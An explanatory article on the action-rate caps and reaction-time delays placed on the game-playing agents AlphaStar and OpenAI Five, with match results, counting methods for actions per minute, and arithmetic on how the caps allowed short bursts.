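# Human-matched limits on the action rate and reaction time of game-playing AI agents

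## Background: the two games, the two agents and why they were slowed down

Human-matched limits hold a game-playing AI agent to roughly the speed at which a skilled person can act and react. The best-known examples, from 2018 and 2019, are the limits on DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2. Both agents beat professional players while restricted in how often or how soon they could act. Players and researchers have disagreed about how fair those restrictions made the contests, especially AlphaStar's first matches, in December 2018.

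### Two games without turns

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game from Blizzard Entertainment, usually played in competition by two players. Each player commands one of three races (the human Terran, the insect-like Zerg or the alien Protoss), which have different units and buildings. A player begins with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on more workers, soldiers, buildings and research into better technology. A player who loses every building loses the game. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues), DeepMind's paper on the final version of AlphaStar.

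StarCraft players do not take turns. *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*, by Čertický, Churchill and colleagues, points out that the game continues even when a player does nothing, so decisions have to be made within fractions of a second. A player who stops to think for a minute, which in chess would only use up a minute on the clock, may find the workers idle and half the army dead.

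Fog also hides every part of the map where a player has no units or buildings, so players send scouts to learn what the opponent is doing. The screen shows a small overview of the whole map but only one area in detail. Players have to keep moving this detailed view, the "camera", to wherever they want to look.

In Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. A team loses when its opponents destroy the "ancient", a structure in its base. Each player controls a single hero with its own abilities. Weak soldiers called "creeps" march towards the enemy base on their own, and heroes collect gold from them and spend it on items that make the heroes stronger. A game lasts about 45 minutes and is again played in real time and under fog.

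The two games demand different kinds of speed because a StarCraft player may command hundreds of units, while a Dota 2 player usually controls one hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's paper on its agent, therefore treats reaction time as the key measure of dexterity in Dota 2 and the rate of commands as the key measure in games like StarCraft. OpenAI also left out the few items that let a Dota player control several units at once, to avoid the technical work of building that ability into the agent.

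### Why fast hands help

Combat in StarCraft II is so fine-grained that an outnumbered player can often win by controlling their soldiers better, according to *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts (Korzekwa, 2019). Players call this detailed control of individual units *micro* and running the economy *macro*.

Players' speed is usually measured in *actions per minute* (APM), the number of commands a player issues per minute under a stated counting rule. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, professionals make more than 300. Their pace varies, and a *burst* is a short stretch in which a player issues commands much faster than their own average. Korzekwa found that a very fast player can average well over 300 APM for several minutes and exceed 600 for five seconds at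 a time.

Many of those commands do nothing. *Effective actions per minute*, or EPM, is APM after the counting tool removes commands it classes as redundant. Korzekwa noticed that early in one of the games against AlphaStar, the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz switched back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either an order, perhaps to warm up his fingers. Commands that do have an effect can also take little effort. In a ten-second burst at 600 APM by Serral, a top player of the time, many of the commands were repeats of a single order, which a player can give just by holding down a key.

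*Reaction time* is the time from an event in the game to the moment the player's response takes effect. *Precision* is how reliably a command reaches the intended unit or place. AlphaStar sent its commands to the game as coordinates and unit identifiers rather than through a mouse and keyboard, so it didn't risk misclicking or pressing the wrong key.

### Fast programs that lost

StarCraft programs were already acting faster than humans when AlphaStar appeared. A tool released in 2009 let programs, or "bots", send commands directly to the original StarCraft, the predecessor of StarCraft II, and universities have held yearly bot competitions since 2010. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of the agent's first matches, most of these bots controlled each unit separately and sustained thousands or even tens of thousands of actions per minute.

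StarCraft bots still lost to good players. After the first competition, at the University of California, Santa Cruz, the hosts wrote in EIS Blog's *Man vs Bot* that even the best entry could not beat an expert. In 2017, Sejong University in Seoul set four bots against Song Byung-gu, one of the best StarCraft players in the world. Song won 4–0 in a total of 27 minutes, according to BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game*. One of the bots, from Norway, performed 19,000 actions per minute, while humans peak at around 600. Song called some of the bots' reactions "stunning" and blamed their defeat on overcautious strategy. Dave Churchill, who organised a contest that a hand-coded bot won, acknowledged in MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout* that bots could beat some amateurs but were nowhere near the experts. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that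 no StarCraft bot had beaten a professional, or even a strong casual player.

The bots' record supports the conclusion that 19,000 commands a minute will not make up for a bad plan in StarCraft. It doesn't show how much that speed would add to a good plan, because none of these bots had one. One hint comes from the simple StarCraft II bots Korzekwa mentions, which could not win a match against a skilled person but steered dozens of units individually in battle, in ways no human could copy. If an agent combined that skill with sound strategy and won, observers would have a hard time telling whether its control or its strategy was responsible.

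### The reasons for slowing the agents down

DeepMind's main argument is that StarCraft's designers built the game around people's physical limits on how fast they react and how many commands they can give, and that removing those limits changes the nature of the game. Vinyals and colleagues add that the extreme speed of the earlier bots made some strategies pointless. For example, attacking two bases at once works because a human defender can look at only one of them at a time, and it loses most of its value against a defender without that limit. MaNa made a similar observation after losing to AlphaStar, telling DeepMind that he had realised how much of his play depended on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

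The other argument for slowing the agents down is that StarCraft rewards rapid clicking, so a computer might beat people without making better decisions than they do. DeepMind wanted a machine that was out-thinking its opponents and "not just out-clicking" them, in the words of Scientific American.

These two arguments call for slightly different limits. If the aim is to preserve the game, the agent should share the human weaknesses the designers counted on, including slips of the hand and divided attention. If the aim is to show better thinking, the limits only need to keep speed from deciding the result, and an agent far slower than any professional would be the best demonstration. DeepMind never claimed to have an exact standard for either. Vinyals and colleagues concede that there is no accepted notion of fairness for real-time matches between people and computers, and they worked out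 the match conditions for the final AlphaStar with professional players and Blizzard employees. They settled on a cap on the number of commands, delays and a restricted camera. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, one of the professionals who advised on these conditions, is also an author of the paper.

OpenAI's motives were more mixed. The Dota 2 game engine advances 30 times a second, and OpenAI Five acted only on every fourth step. Berner and colleagues say they did this both to make the game run faster on their computers and to bring the agent's reactions closer to the human scale. OpenAI lengthened the agent's reaction time further in the summer of 2018, before its first match against former professionals. OpenAI reported no sign that this had changed the agent's play, and credited the agent's strength more to teamwork and coordination than to reflexes.

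### How the agents learned

Both agents were neural networks that improved through reinforcement learning, in which a program plays, receives a reward for good results and adjusts itself to make the choices behind those results more likely. The two agents were very different when this training began.

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar's network on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent to predict, step by step, what the human would do next. Imitation alone produced an agent that ranked above 84 per cent of human players. Reinforcement learning followed in what Vinyals and colleagues call a league, a growing population of agents that played one another, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. Agents were rewarded for winning and penalised when their choices drifted from those of the imitation stage, which kept a range of human strategies in play.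 The final version trained in the league for 44 days. The version that played TLO and MaNa in December 2018 had gone through the same two stages on a smaller scale, with 14 days of league play, one race and a single map.

OpenAI Five's network began with random settings and learned by *self-play*, playing 80 per cent of its games against the latest version of itself and 20 per cent against older ones. In the first games the heroes walked aimlessly around the map, but after several days they were using basic human strategies (OpenAI, 2018). Because wins were rare and came only at the end of a 45-minute game, the agent also earned rewards during play for things like gold and destroyed towers. Five copies of the network each controlled a hero, while hand-written rules handled a few chores such as the order of purchases. By April 2019 the agent had accumulated about 45,000 years of play in ten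 months, according to OpenAI (2019).

DeepMind attributes AlphaStar's fairly low average APM partly to its training on human replays, so some of its tempo was learned from people rather than imposed by a cap. OpenAI Five was not trained on human play, so any human-like timing had to come from how OpenAI connected it to the game or from whatever behavior won games during training.

### The matches, June 2018 to October 2019

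The table gives the main results. The OpenAI Five results come from Berner and colleagues, and the AlphaStar results come from Korzekwa, from Vinyals and colleagues, and from Scientific American. "Private" means that the public could not watch at the time. DeepMind kept both of its December victories secret until 24 January 2019.

| Date | Agent | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | OpenAI Five | A team of OpenAI staff and a team from the audience | Won all 4 games |
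| 5 August 2018 | OpenAI Five | A team of Dota commentators and former professionals | Won 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | OpenAI Five | Team Secret (private) | Lost 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | OpenAI Five | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese star players | Lost both games |
| 5 October 2018 | OpenAI Five | Team Lithium (private) | Won 3–0 |
| 12 December 2018 | AlphaStar | TLO (private) | Won 5–0 |
| 19 December 2018 | AlphaStar | MaNa (private) | Won 5–0 |
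| 16 January 2019 | OpenAI Five | SG Esports (private) | Won 4–0 |
| 24 January 2019 | AlphaStar, prototype with a restricted camera | MaNa | Lost the only game |
| 1 February 2019 | OpenAI Five | Alliance (private) | Won 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OpenAI Five | OG, the reigning world champions | Won 2–0 |
| 18–21 April 2019 | OpenAI Five | 3,193 teams from the public | Won 7,215 of 7,257 games |
| Summer 2019 | AlphaStar | Players on Blizzard's European online ladder | Top league (Grandmaster) with all three races; the final version won 61 of 90 games |
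| 30 October 2019 | AlphaStar | None | DeepMind's paper appears in *Nature* |

Some of these scores make the agents look stronger than they were. TLO normally plays Zerg but played Protoss against AlphaStar, which could then play only that race. In the public Dota games, many people quit early, some as soon as both sides had chosen their heroes. Berner and colleagues counted every abandoned game as a win for the agent, and these account for 3,140 of its 7,215 wins. The ladder games were a more natural test. Players had to opt in, as Blizzard Entertainment's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* explained in advance, but AlphaStar used anonymous accounts, so they were not supposed to know when they were playing it.

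## Action-rate limits: how actions are counted and capped

To keep AlphaStar near human speed, DeepMind used an *action-rate cap*, a rule that blocks commands beyond a fixed number within a time window. The cap was tighter on the European ladder in the summer of 2019 than in the December 2018 matches against TLO and MaNa. A cap's strictness depends on the length of its windows and on what counts as one action. What counts as an action causes a lot of confusion, because figures for AlphaStar and its human opponents are often based on different ways of counting.

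### The cap in the December 2018 matches

Oriol Vinyals, who led the AlphaStar team with David Silver, gave the limits in a public Q&A in January 2019. AlphaStar could average at most 600 actions per minute over five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over 60 seconds. The software ignored any actions beyond these limits. Vinyals said that DeepMind had consulted TLO and Blizzard, and that the values came from human statistics.

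These rates are easier to compare as counts. A cap of this kind sets a number k(w) for each window length w, and the agent may take no more than k(w) actions in any stretch of w seconds. For AlphaStar, 600 actions a minute over five seconds gives k(5) = 600 × 5/60 = 50. The same calculation gives k(15) = 100, k(30) = 160 and k(60) = 300.

Windows like these limit bursts more tightly than a cap on the whole-game average would. An average of 300 actions a minute over a ten-minute game allows 3,000 actions, and an agent that sat idle for eight minutes could take them all in the last two, at 1,500 a minute. Under the December cap, an agent that has been idle for an hour can still take only 50 actions in the next five seconds.

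But none of the four windows controls how the agent spaces its actions within it. StarCraft II advances in steps of about 45 milliseconds, or 22.4 steps a second at the speed people normally play. An agent that issues one command at every step issues 50 commands in 50 × 0.045 = 2.25 seconds. During that burst, its rate is 60/0.045, or about 1,330 commands a minute, more than twice the highest rate in the rule. If it then does nothing for 2.75 seconds, the five-second count is exactly 50 and the agent violates no window.

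An agent could also repeat bursts of 50 commands indefinitely and stay within all four limits, if it started them at seconds 0, 5, 15, 30, 35 and 45 of every minute. It would issue 1,330 commands a minute for 13.5 seconds of each minute and be idle for the rest, averaging 300 commands a minute.

All this assumes the strictest reading of the rule, in which the windows slide continuously. Vinyals's wording could also describe fixed periods, with the count resetting to zero at the end of each one. The agent could then issue 100 commands in 4.5 seconds by putting one burst at the end of a period and another at the start of the next.

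AlphaStar's interface allowed it to issue a command at every game step. In the final version, as Vinyals and colleagues describe it, the agent receives an observation, sends one action and chooses how many game steps to wait before its next observation. They warn that computers can precisely execute different actions from one step to the next. The agent could not choose several different actions within a single step, so its ceiling was about 22 actions a second.

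That ceiling rules out some of the examples people put to DeepMind in January 2019. One questioner imagined 2,500 actions in one second followed by four idle seconds, which is 50 times what the five-second limit allows. Another corrected this to 50 actions in one second. The limit would allow that, but the interface would need more than two seconds to pass them on. A third person's figure of 34 useful actions in a second is also too high for the interface. The critics were still right that the limit allowed bursts well above 600 actions a minute.

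AlphaStar may have been slower than the interface allowed. Silver said that its network took around 50 milliseconds to compute an action, slightly longer than a game step. If the agent had to finish one computation before starting the next, 50 commands would have taken at least 2.5 seconds. If it could act only on every second step, they would have taken about 4.5 seconds, at roughly 670 a minute, and the loophole would have given it very little advantage. The arithmetic therefore gives only an upper bound on AlphaStar's speed, and measuring how fast it actually fought would require the replays.

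### The cap on the ladder

For the ladder games, DeepMind replaced the four limits with a single limit of 22 non-duplicate actions in any five-second window. Vinyals and colleagues write that a monitoring layer between the agent and the game enforced it. They say this created an "action economy", in which the agent has to decide which actions matter most.

A cap of 22 actions per five seconds averages 264 a minute. At one command per 0.045-second game step, the agent could take all 22 actions in 22 × 0.045 = 0.99 seconds, then have to wait about four seconds. The table compares the two caps, assuming sliding windows and at most one command per step.

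| Window | Most actions, December 2018 cap | Most actions, 2019 ladder cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 22 | 22 |
| 2 seconds | 44 | 22 |
| 5 seconds | 50 | 22 |
| 15 seconds | 100 | 66 |
| 30 seconds | 160 | 132 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 264 |

The tighter limits cut the agent's allowed actions by more than half over five seconds, but by only 12 per cent over a minute. They made no difference over a single second, because the speed of the game was already the tighter limit. Fights that take several seconds of continuous control would have become much harder for AlphaStar, but a one-second burst of actions would have been as easy as before.

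The ladder cap also counted camera moves, which AlphaStar had not needed in December because it received details of every visible unit on the map. The ladder version had to move a camera, and each move used one of its 22 actions, according to a footnote in DeepMind's October 2019 announcement. Vinyals had said in January that a game with camera moves involves two or three times as many actions as a game without them. If the ladder version moved its camera in that proportion, only about 7 to 11 of every 22 actions were left for commanding units. In a fight that fit on one screen, though, it could use all 22 to command units because it didn't need to move the camera.

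Vinyals and colleagues report that the final version of AlphaStar set its own delay before each new observation of the game, and that this delay averaged 370 milliseconds. At one action per observation, that is about 160 actions a minute, well below the cap of 264. The cap would have made a difference only in the busiest moments.

### Why the same play gives different numbers

Both caps count *agent actions*, which are single commands that the AI issues through its software interface. In the ladder version, one agent action could contain a selection of units, an ability such as "attack", and a target. A person does these things separately, and the game's own APM counter scores them separately too. It adds one for selecting units, recalling a saved group of them (a "control group"), right-clicking, or giving a command without a target, such as "stop". It adds two for a command with a target,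 such as an attack, and nothing for camera movements.

One agent action can therefore add up to three to the game's APM, as DeepMind's footnote confirms. The game reports EPM as well. Here is how the three counts treat some simple events:

| Event | Agent actions under the ladder cap | Game's APM | Game's EPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select new units and order them to attack a target | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Select new units and order them to stop | 1 | 2 | 2 |
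| Repeat an attack order that the selected units already have | 0, if the cap treats it as a duplicate | 2 | 0, if the filter catches it |
| Move the camera | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The counts in these columns can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. Issuing many attack orders produces a high count on the game's counter, but looking around the map adds nothing to that counter and still uses up the agent's allowance.

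This explains why viewers of the December replays saw AlphaStar's APM rise far above 600, the limit DeepMind had stated. The "current" APM in a replay is an average over the last five seconds. If each of the 50 actions AlphaStar was allowed in that time counted as three, the replay would show 150 actions in five seconds, or 1,800 a minute, assuming the December agent bundled its commands as the ladder version did. When a viewer pointed to one such moment, Vinyals replied that DeepMind was capping its own count and that Blizzard's counter applied multipliers.

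The reply resolves the apparent breach but leaves the origin of the 600 limit unclear, because Vinyals did not specify which count the human statistics used. If DeepMind took human peaks from the game's counter and applied the same numbers to agent actions, the cap was up to three times looser than the human figures it was meant to match. This error would not have occurred if DeepMind had first converted the human replays into agent actions.

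For the ladder version, Vinyals and colleagues published APM figures from the game for both AlphaStar and people:

| Race | AlphaStar, average | AlphaStar, maximum | Humans, average | Humans, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 755 | 260 | 890 |
| Protoss | 205 | 621 | 234 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 259 | 1,192 | 317 | 4,199 |

If 22 agent actions in five seconds each counted as three, the total would be 66, or 792 a minute. AlphaStar's Terran and Protoss maximums are below that, but its Zerg maximum is far above it. If these peaks are five-second averages, like the game's running display, the extra Zerg actions probably came from duplicates, which the game counts and the cap does not. AlphaStar's actions included a setting for repeating a command, and Zerg players often want to repeat commands to hatch a batch of identical units.

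Human maximums are inflated too. A rate of 4,199 actions a minute is 70 a second, faster than anyone can press keys, but the game also counts the repeats from a held-down key. In the December matches, TLO averaged 678 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 277 for AlphaStar. Five days after publishing these numbers, DeepMind added a note attributing TLO's high average to rapid-fire hotkeys and the keys TLO used to reassign units between control groups. MaNa's average is a better comparison with AlphaStar's, though it also includes many commands that did nothing.

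*Characterizing Human vs Machine Gameplay in StarCraft II* (Peters, Esfandiari and West, 2020) examined 45,834 games between people and found an average of 90 actions per minute (APM). In one game, a highly ranked player reached 1,479 APM by needlessly switching between groups of buildings several times a second. The researchers otherwise saw this only in bots and suspected that the player was using a script. Across all the human games, players with higher APM tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.65). The correlation was only 0.15 in 798 games between bots, which averaged 3,465 APM. APM is a rough sign of skill in people because their speed increases with experience, but in bots it mostly reflects how they were programmed.

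### What counts as an effective action

Effective actions per minute (EPM) is meant to exclude empty clicks, so a tool that measures it needs rules for deciding which clicks are empty. *APM Types*, a manual page for the replay-analysis program Sc2gears, lists that program's rules. The program discards a command that the player cancels within about 0.83 seconds, along with the cancellation. It discards a selection if the player moves on within about a quarter of a second without giving an order. When a player repeats certain commands within about 0.42 seconds, including move, attack and right-click, it discards the earlier one, even if the two commands point to different places. It also discards commands that the game has marked as failed, which often happens when someone holds down a key. If holding a key successfully orders ten units, this last rule does not remove the extra nine orders.

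These rules are sensible guesses about how people play. A person who orders the same soldiers to two different places within 0.42 seconds has probably changed their mind. An agent might have sent two groups to two places in that time, and both orders would matter. Unless the filter also checks which units received each order, it will discard some of the agent's most skilled play and make the agent look slower than it was.

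AlphaStar also made empty clicks, which it had learned from human replays. Vinyals said that it often repeated move commands and flicked its camera around early in the game, and that its EPM was substantially lower than its APM. This is a fair point about averages but less reassuring about fights, since an agent could waste actions in quiet periods and none in battle. DeepMind acknowledged in a note that AlphaStar's effective bursts were sometimes faster than those of both professionals.

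Tools also differ in which clicks they count and when they start counting. Liquipedia's *Actions per Minute* shows that BWChart, a program for the original StarCraft, ignores clicks on the small overview map and on empty ground. Sc2gears leaves out the first 90 seconds of each game by default, which removes much of the finger-warming at the start. Older versions of StarCraft II calculated APM with the game's internal clock, which advances 1 minute and 24 seconds per real minute at the usual playing speed. A player who made 300 actions in a real minute would therefore have seen an APM of about 214. Blizzard also had the APM and EPM labels the wrong way round for a while. AlphaStar played on later versions that use real time, so the clock and label problems affect only comparisons with old human records.

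### A fixed pace in the 2017 research environment

Before AlphaStar, DeepMind had used a much simpler limit. In their paper *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) introduced PySC2, a free software environment for training agents to play the game. In their experiments, the agent acted once every eight game steps. They gave this as about 180 actions per minute (APM) and called it a reasonable choice for intermediate players. At 22.4 steps a second, this is 168 APM.

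The 180 APM in those experiments was a setting that researchers could change. Some people expected AlphaStar to keep to the same pace, and one of the first questions Vinyals was asked in January 2019 was why its APM was so far above 180.

An agent that acts every eight steps leaves at least 357 milliseconds between actions, so it cannot produce a burst. But the count again depends on the interface. To move soldiers across the map, a person presses the M key, may hold shift to queue the order, and clicks on the destination. PySC2 treated all of this as one action but counted selecting the soldiers separately, so an order to newly selected units took two actions in the 2017 experiments. In its ladder games, AlphaStar could select units and give them an order in one action. Its cap of 264 actions a minute therefore allowed as many of these orders as a cap of 528 would have under the earlier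 count.

### Other ways to shape a cap

The simplest way to close the loophole in the December cap would be to add a shorter window, such as a limit of ten actions in any one second, which is the same rate of 600 a minute. The agent could still issue ten commands in the first 0.45 seconds, but it would then have to wait for the next second to begin. Fifty commands would take about 4.5 seconds instead of 2.25, and slightly longer with a limit of five actions per half-second.

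Choosing the numbers is difficult because people do not click evenly. A professional who averages 600 APM for five seconds will probably exceed that rate in some of those seconds, so a one-second limit calculated from a five-second average would forbid bursts that humans produce. DeepMind would have needed to measure human peaks separately for each window length, using the same definition of an action for people and the agent.

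A minimum gap between actions, as in PySC2, rules out bursts, but the same limit applies in fights and quiet periods. The gap must also be a whole number of game steps, so the choices are coarse. A two-step gap allows 672 actions a minute, and a three-step gap allows 448. With a three-step gap, an agent could never match a professional's burst at 600, yet it could keep up 448 for the whole game, which is more than MaNa's average of 390. A designer would also need a cap over a longer window to limit the average.

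Another suggestion from the public discussion was to give the agent a small penalty for every click during training, so that it would unlearn the empty clicks it had copied from humans. This would probably work for that purpose, but it is a poor way to limit bursts. AlphaStar's reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. With a penalty of 0.0001 per action, it would lose 0.2 over a game of 2,000 actions, which is enough to discourage pointless clicks. But it would lose only 0.005 for a burst of 50 actions in a decisive fight, so the burst would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of winning by more than a quarter of a percentage point. A larger penalty for actions that follow closely on one another would discourage bursts more, although an agent could still make them.

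A hard limit can also weight actions differently, by giving the agent a fixed budget of points for each time window and having different actions use up different amounts. The game's own scoring would be a convenient source of point values. With a budget of 50 points per five seconds, the agent could select new units and order an attack 16 times, compared with 22 times under the ladder cap and 50 under the December cap. Its limit would then be in the same units as the human APM figures. Camera moves would need their own point value, because the game's counter gives them zero points and an agent that could move the camera without limit could inspect the whole map almost at once.

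Blizzard's weights are still only a rough guide to human effort. Recalling a saved group with one key and drawing a box around some soldiers with the mouse both count as one action. One of Vinyals's questioners hinted at this problem by pointing out that dragging takes longer than clicking. Picking three particular soldiers out of a crowd of thirty takes a person longer still, while AlphaStar could select any set of units in a single action, with nothing extra added to its count.

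## Reaction-time limits: where an agent's delay comes from

An action-rate cap limits how many commands an agent can issue in a given period, but not how quickly it responds to an event. An agent allowed one action a minute could still act a few hundredths of a second after an enemy appears. Developers who want human-like reactions therefore need a separate delay between an event in the game and the agent's response.

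An agent's reaction delay has three parts. First, if the agent observes the game only at intervals, it may have to wait for an observation that includes the event it will react to. Its neural network then takes time to compute a response. Finally, the software takes time to pass information from the game to the agent and back. The last two delays stay roughly constant whatever is happening in the game, so most of the variation in an agent's reaction time comes from the wait for an observation.

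### AlphaStar's delays

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar's delay averaged 350 milliseconds in the December 2018 matches. David Silver explained in a public Q&A in January 2019 that AlphaStar observed the game every 250 milliseconds on average, its network took about 50 milliseconds to compute an action, and communication with the game added another 50.

This sum includes the whole gap between two observations, but only events that occur just after an observation wait that long. The wait shrinks to almost nothing for events just before the next observation. If AlphaStar had observed the game exactly every 250 milliseconds, the average wait would have been 125 milliseconds. Its reaction time would have ranged from 100 to 350 milliseconds, with an average of 225.

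But AlphaStar's observations were unevenly spaced, which makes the average wait longer. Suppose half the gaps last 50 milliseconds and the other half 450. The average gap is 250 milliseconds, but the long gaps take up 90 per cent of the time, so an event has a 90 per cent chance of falling in one. The average wait is then 0.9 × 225 + 0.1 × 25 = 205 milliseconds. In general, the average wait equals the average of the squared gaps divided by twice the average gap. AlphaStar's average reaction time to an event at a random moment was therefore at least 225 milliseconds, and with very uneven gaps it could have been more than 350.

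Like the later ladder version, the December AlphaStar chose these gaps itself. Silver said it first learned their length by imitating the pace of human play, and that reinforcement learning could then lengthen or shorten them.

The pauses between a person's clicks don't reliably show how fast that person reacts. A player who clicks four times a second while building a base is mostly carrying out a plan, and may not be reacting to anything. So 250 milliseconds of AlphaStar's 350-millisecond delay was a pattern copied from human clicking, which further training could change. The remaining 100 milliseconds was computing time.

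The version that played on the European ladder in the summer of 2019 was slower. Vinyals and colleagues report a delay of about 110 milliseconds between an observation and the resulting action, plus a wait chosen by the agent that averaged 370 milliseconds. Silver's way of adding these gives about 480 milliseconds. The average reaction time would have been about 300 milliseconds if the observations had been evenly spaced.

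The 110-millisecond delay applied in live games but not in training, so AlphaStar's commands arrived about two and a half game steps later on the ladder than in training. This was probably a slight handicap, because an agent that trains with a delay can learn to allow for it, for example by ordering a retreat a little earlier.

AlphaStar's self-chosen waits could also last several seconds, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that it might therefore react late to something unexpected. It had to choose in advance when it would next observe the game, whereas a person looking elsewhere can turn back when an alarm sounds. One participant in the January Q&A thought the earlier version sometimes looked like an excellent player on a slow connection, because it failed to pull back units it had ample time to save.

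### Why an average of 350 milliseconds is misleading

An agent that chooses when to observe the game can be slow on average and still react very quickly in fights. Suppose that AlphaStar observes the game 240 times a minute, or every 250 milliseconds on average, and that 50 of those observations fall within a single five-second fight, 100 milliseconds apart. It could act after each of those 50 without exceeding the December cap. The other 190 observations are spread over the remaining 55 seconds, about 290 milliseconds apart.

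By Silver's method, the average delay over the minute is still 350 milliseconds. But during the fight, AlphaStar responds to events in 100 to 200 milliseconds, about 150 on average. Its gaps in the quiet periods are only 40 milliseconds longer than before, which is enough to offset the faster responses. Fights take up so little of a typical game that they barely affect the average over the whole game.

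Some evidence suggests that AlphaStar did speed up in this way. Korzekwa found that its action rate peaked in combat, when it seemed to be using actions it had saved up. In the ladder version, each action followed a new observation, and if the December version worked the same way, it must have observed the game most often when it was acting fastest. DeepMind published a small chart of AlphaStar's delays along with the average. One participant in the Q&A read the shortest delay on it as 67 milliseconds, and another estimated that almost a third were below 100. Both read the chart by eye, and it covered whole games rather than fights, but their figures suggest that some responses were far quicker than the average.

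DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had beaten TLO and MaNa through better decisions rather than faster reactions. Its announcement cited AlphaStar's average delay and a newer agent that had to move a camera and was nearly as strong as the original in internal tests. Comparing the two agents provides evidence about the effect of the camera. To measure the effect of reaction time, DeepMind would have had to vary only the delay.

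### OpenAI Five's timing

OpenAI Five could not speed up during fights because it observed the game at a fixed rate. A frame of Dota 2 lasts about 33 milliseconds, and the agent made one observation and could take one action every four frames. This limited it to 7.5 actions a second, or 450 a minute, for each hero. According to OpenAI, the June 2018 version averaged only 150 to 170 actions a minute, well below that limit.

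OpenAI's Dota 2 agent observed the game every four frames, which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, compared to playing with your eyes closed and opening them only on those frames. In The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018), he also explained how to calculate the reaction time of the June version. An event reaches the agent zero, one, two or three frames after it happens, or 1.5 frames later on average. The agent can respond on the next frame at the earliest, which brings the average to 2.5 frames, or about 82.5 milliseconds.

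OpenAI rounded this delay to 80 milliseconds and acknowledged that it was shorter than a person's. Its earlier bot for one-on-one games had reacted in 67 milliseconds. OpenAI thought such differences mattered most in that format, although it noted that professionals had adapted to the bot and were using it for practice.

In July 2018, OpenAI announced an increase in the reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, which it described as much closer to human level. The Register (2018) reported that the increase was meant to give human players a chance.

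According to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI's final version let the game run for another four frames after each observation while the network chose an action, whereas a simple setup would have paused the game. It carried out the action when the next observation was ready. An event therefore had to wait one to four frames to be included in an observation and another four for the response. The total delay was five to eight frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217.

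This average is 6.5 frames, four more than Brockman's 2.5, so the change in the summer of 2018 was probably the introduction of this overlap, with OpenAI rounding 217 milliseconds down to 200. The overlap meant that neither the game nor the network had to wait for the other. Berner and colleagues describe the slower reactions as a tradeoff for using their computers more efficiently.

The agent could also choose which of the next four frames each action would happen on. Two actions could have landed on consecutive frames, 33 milliseconds apart, if the agent placed one on the last frame of a four-frame period and the next on the first frame of the following period. But the network never learned to use this option, and OpenAI found that the agent did better when it always acted on the first frame.

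The published average reaction times are 350 milliseconds for AlphaStar and 217 for OpenAI Five. They differ mostly because Silver's figure for AlphaStar includes the whole gap between observations. The last column of the table puts all the agents on the same basis by assuming that each one's observations are evenly spaced.

| Agent | Time between observations | Shortest reaction | Average reaction with even spacing |
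|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, June 2018 | 133 ms, fixed | 33 ms | 83 ms |
| OpenAI Five, final version | 133 ms, fixed | 167 ms | 217 ms |
| AlphaStar, December 2018 | 250 ms on average, chosen by the agent | About 100 ms | 225 ms |
| AlphaStar, summer 2019 | 370 ms on average, chosen by the agent | About 110 ms | 300 ms |

On this basis, the December AlphaStar and the final OpenAI Five reacted almost equally fast. AlphaStar's uneven spacing would have raised its average reaction time above 225 milliseconds, but it could also respond in about 100 milliseconds, while OpenAI Five always took at least 167.

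OpenAI's remark that it saw no change in the agent's play after the July increase in reaction time is weak evidence that reaction time was unimportant. OpenAI made the remark before the slower agent had played the former professionals. The agent also trained against copies of itself, and if both sides slow down equally, their games may look much the same even though the agent could have lost part of its advantage over people. A proper test would have matched both versions against the same human teams.

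### The Axe incident

Spectators began to doubt the 200-millisecond figure at OpenAI's showcase in San Francisco on 5 August 2018. OpenAI said the human team ranked in the top 0.05 per cent of players. One of them chose Axe, a hero who can force nearby enemies to attack him. Axe players usually try to teleport a short distance into the middle of the enemy team, using an item, and then use this ability before anyone can respond.

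At a showcase of OpenAI Five, the agent used Hex, a spell that turns an enemy into a harmless animal for a few seconds, against the enemy hero Axe. Alex Irpan, who writes a blog on machine learning, recalled that the agent cast Hex instantly whenever Axe jumped into range, which made jumping in useless. Irpan would never expect people to do this consistently, and remembered that reaction time was among the first topics in the question session afterwards. Another spectator wrote that the agent had disabled several threats before a trained human could have taken in what was happening.

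The players had similar impressions. In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, MoonMeander described being about to kill one of the agent's heroes when a courier, the unit that carries items to players, arrived with a healing item, which the hero used at once. MoonMeander was certain that no human could have done the same. A teammate, Fogged, was struck by how quickly the agent judged whether it was strong enough to attack, which human teams usually stop to consider.

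Some spectators thought OpenAI's figure was wrong. When the agent played at The International, Dota's world championship, later that month, a participant in a discussion thread started by the writer gwern said its reactions were obviously faster than 200 milliseconds. Others accepted the figure but objected to the limit. One thought the agent probably did take 200 milliseconds to react, but considered this still far too fast and called its instant disabling of the hero Axe superhuman and unfair.

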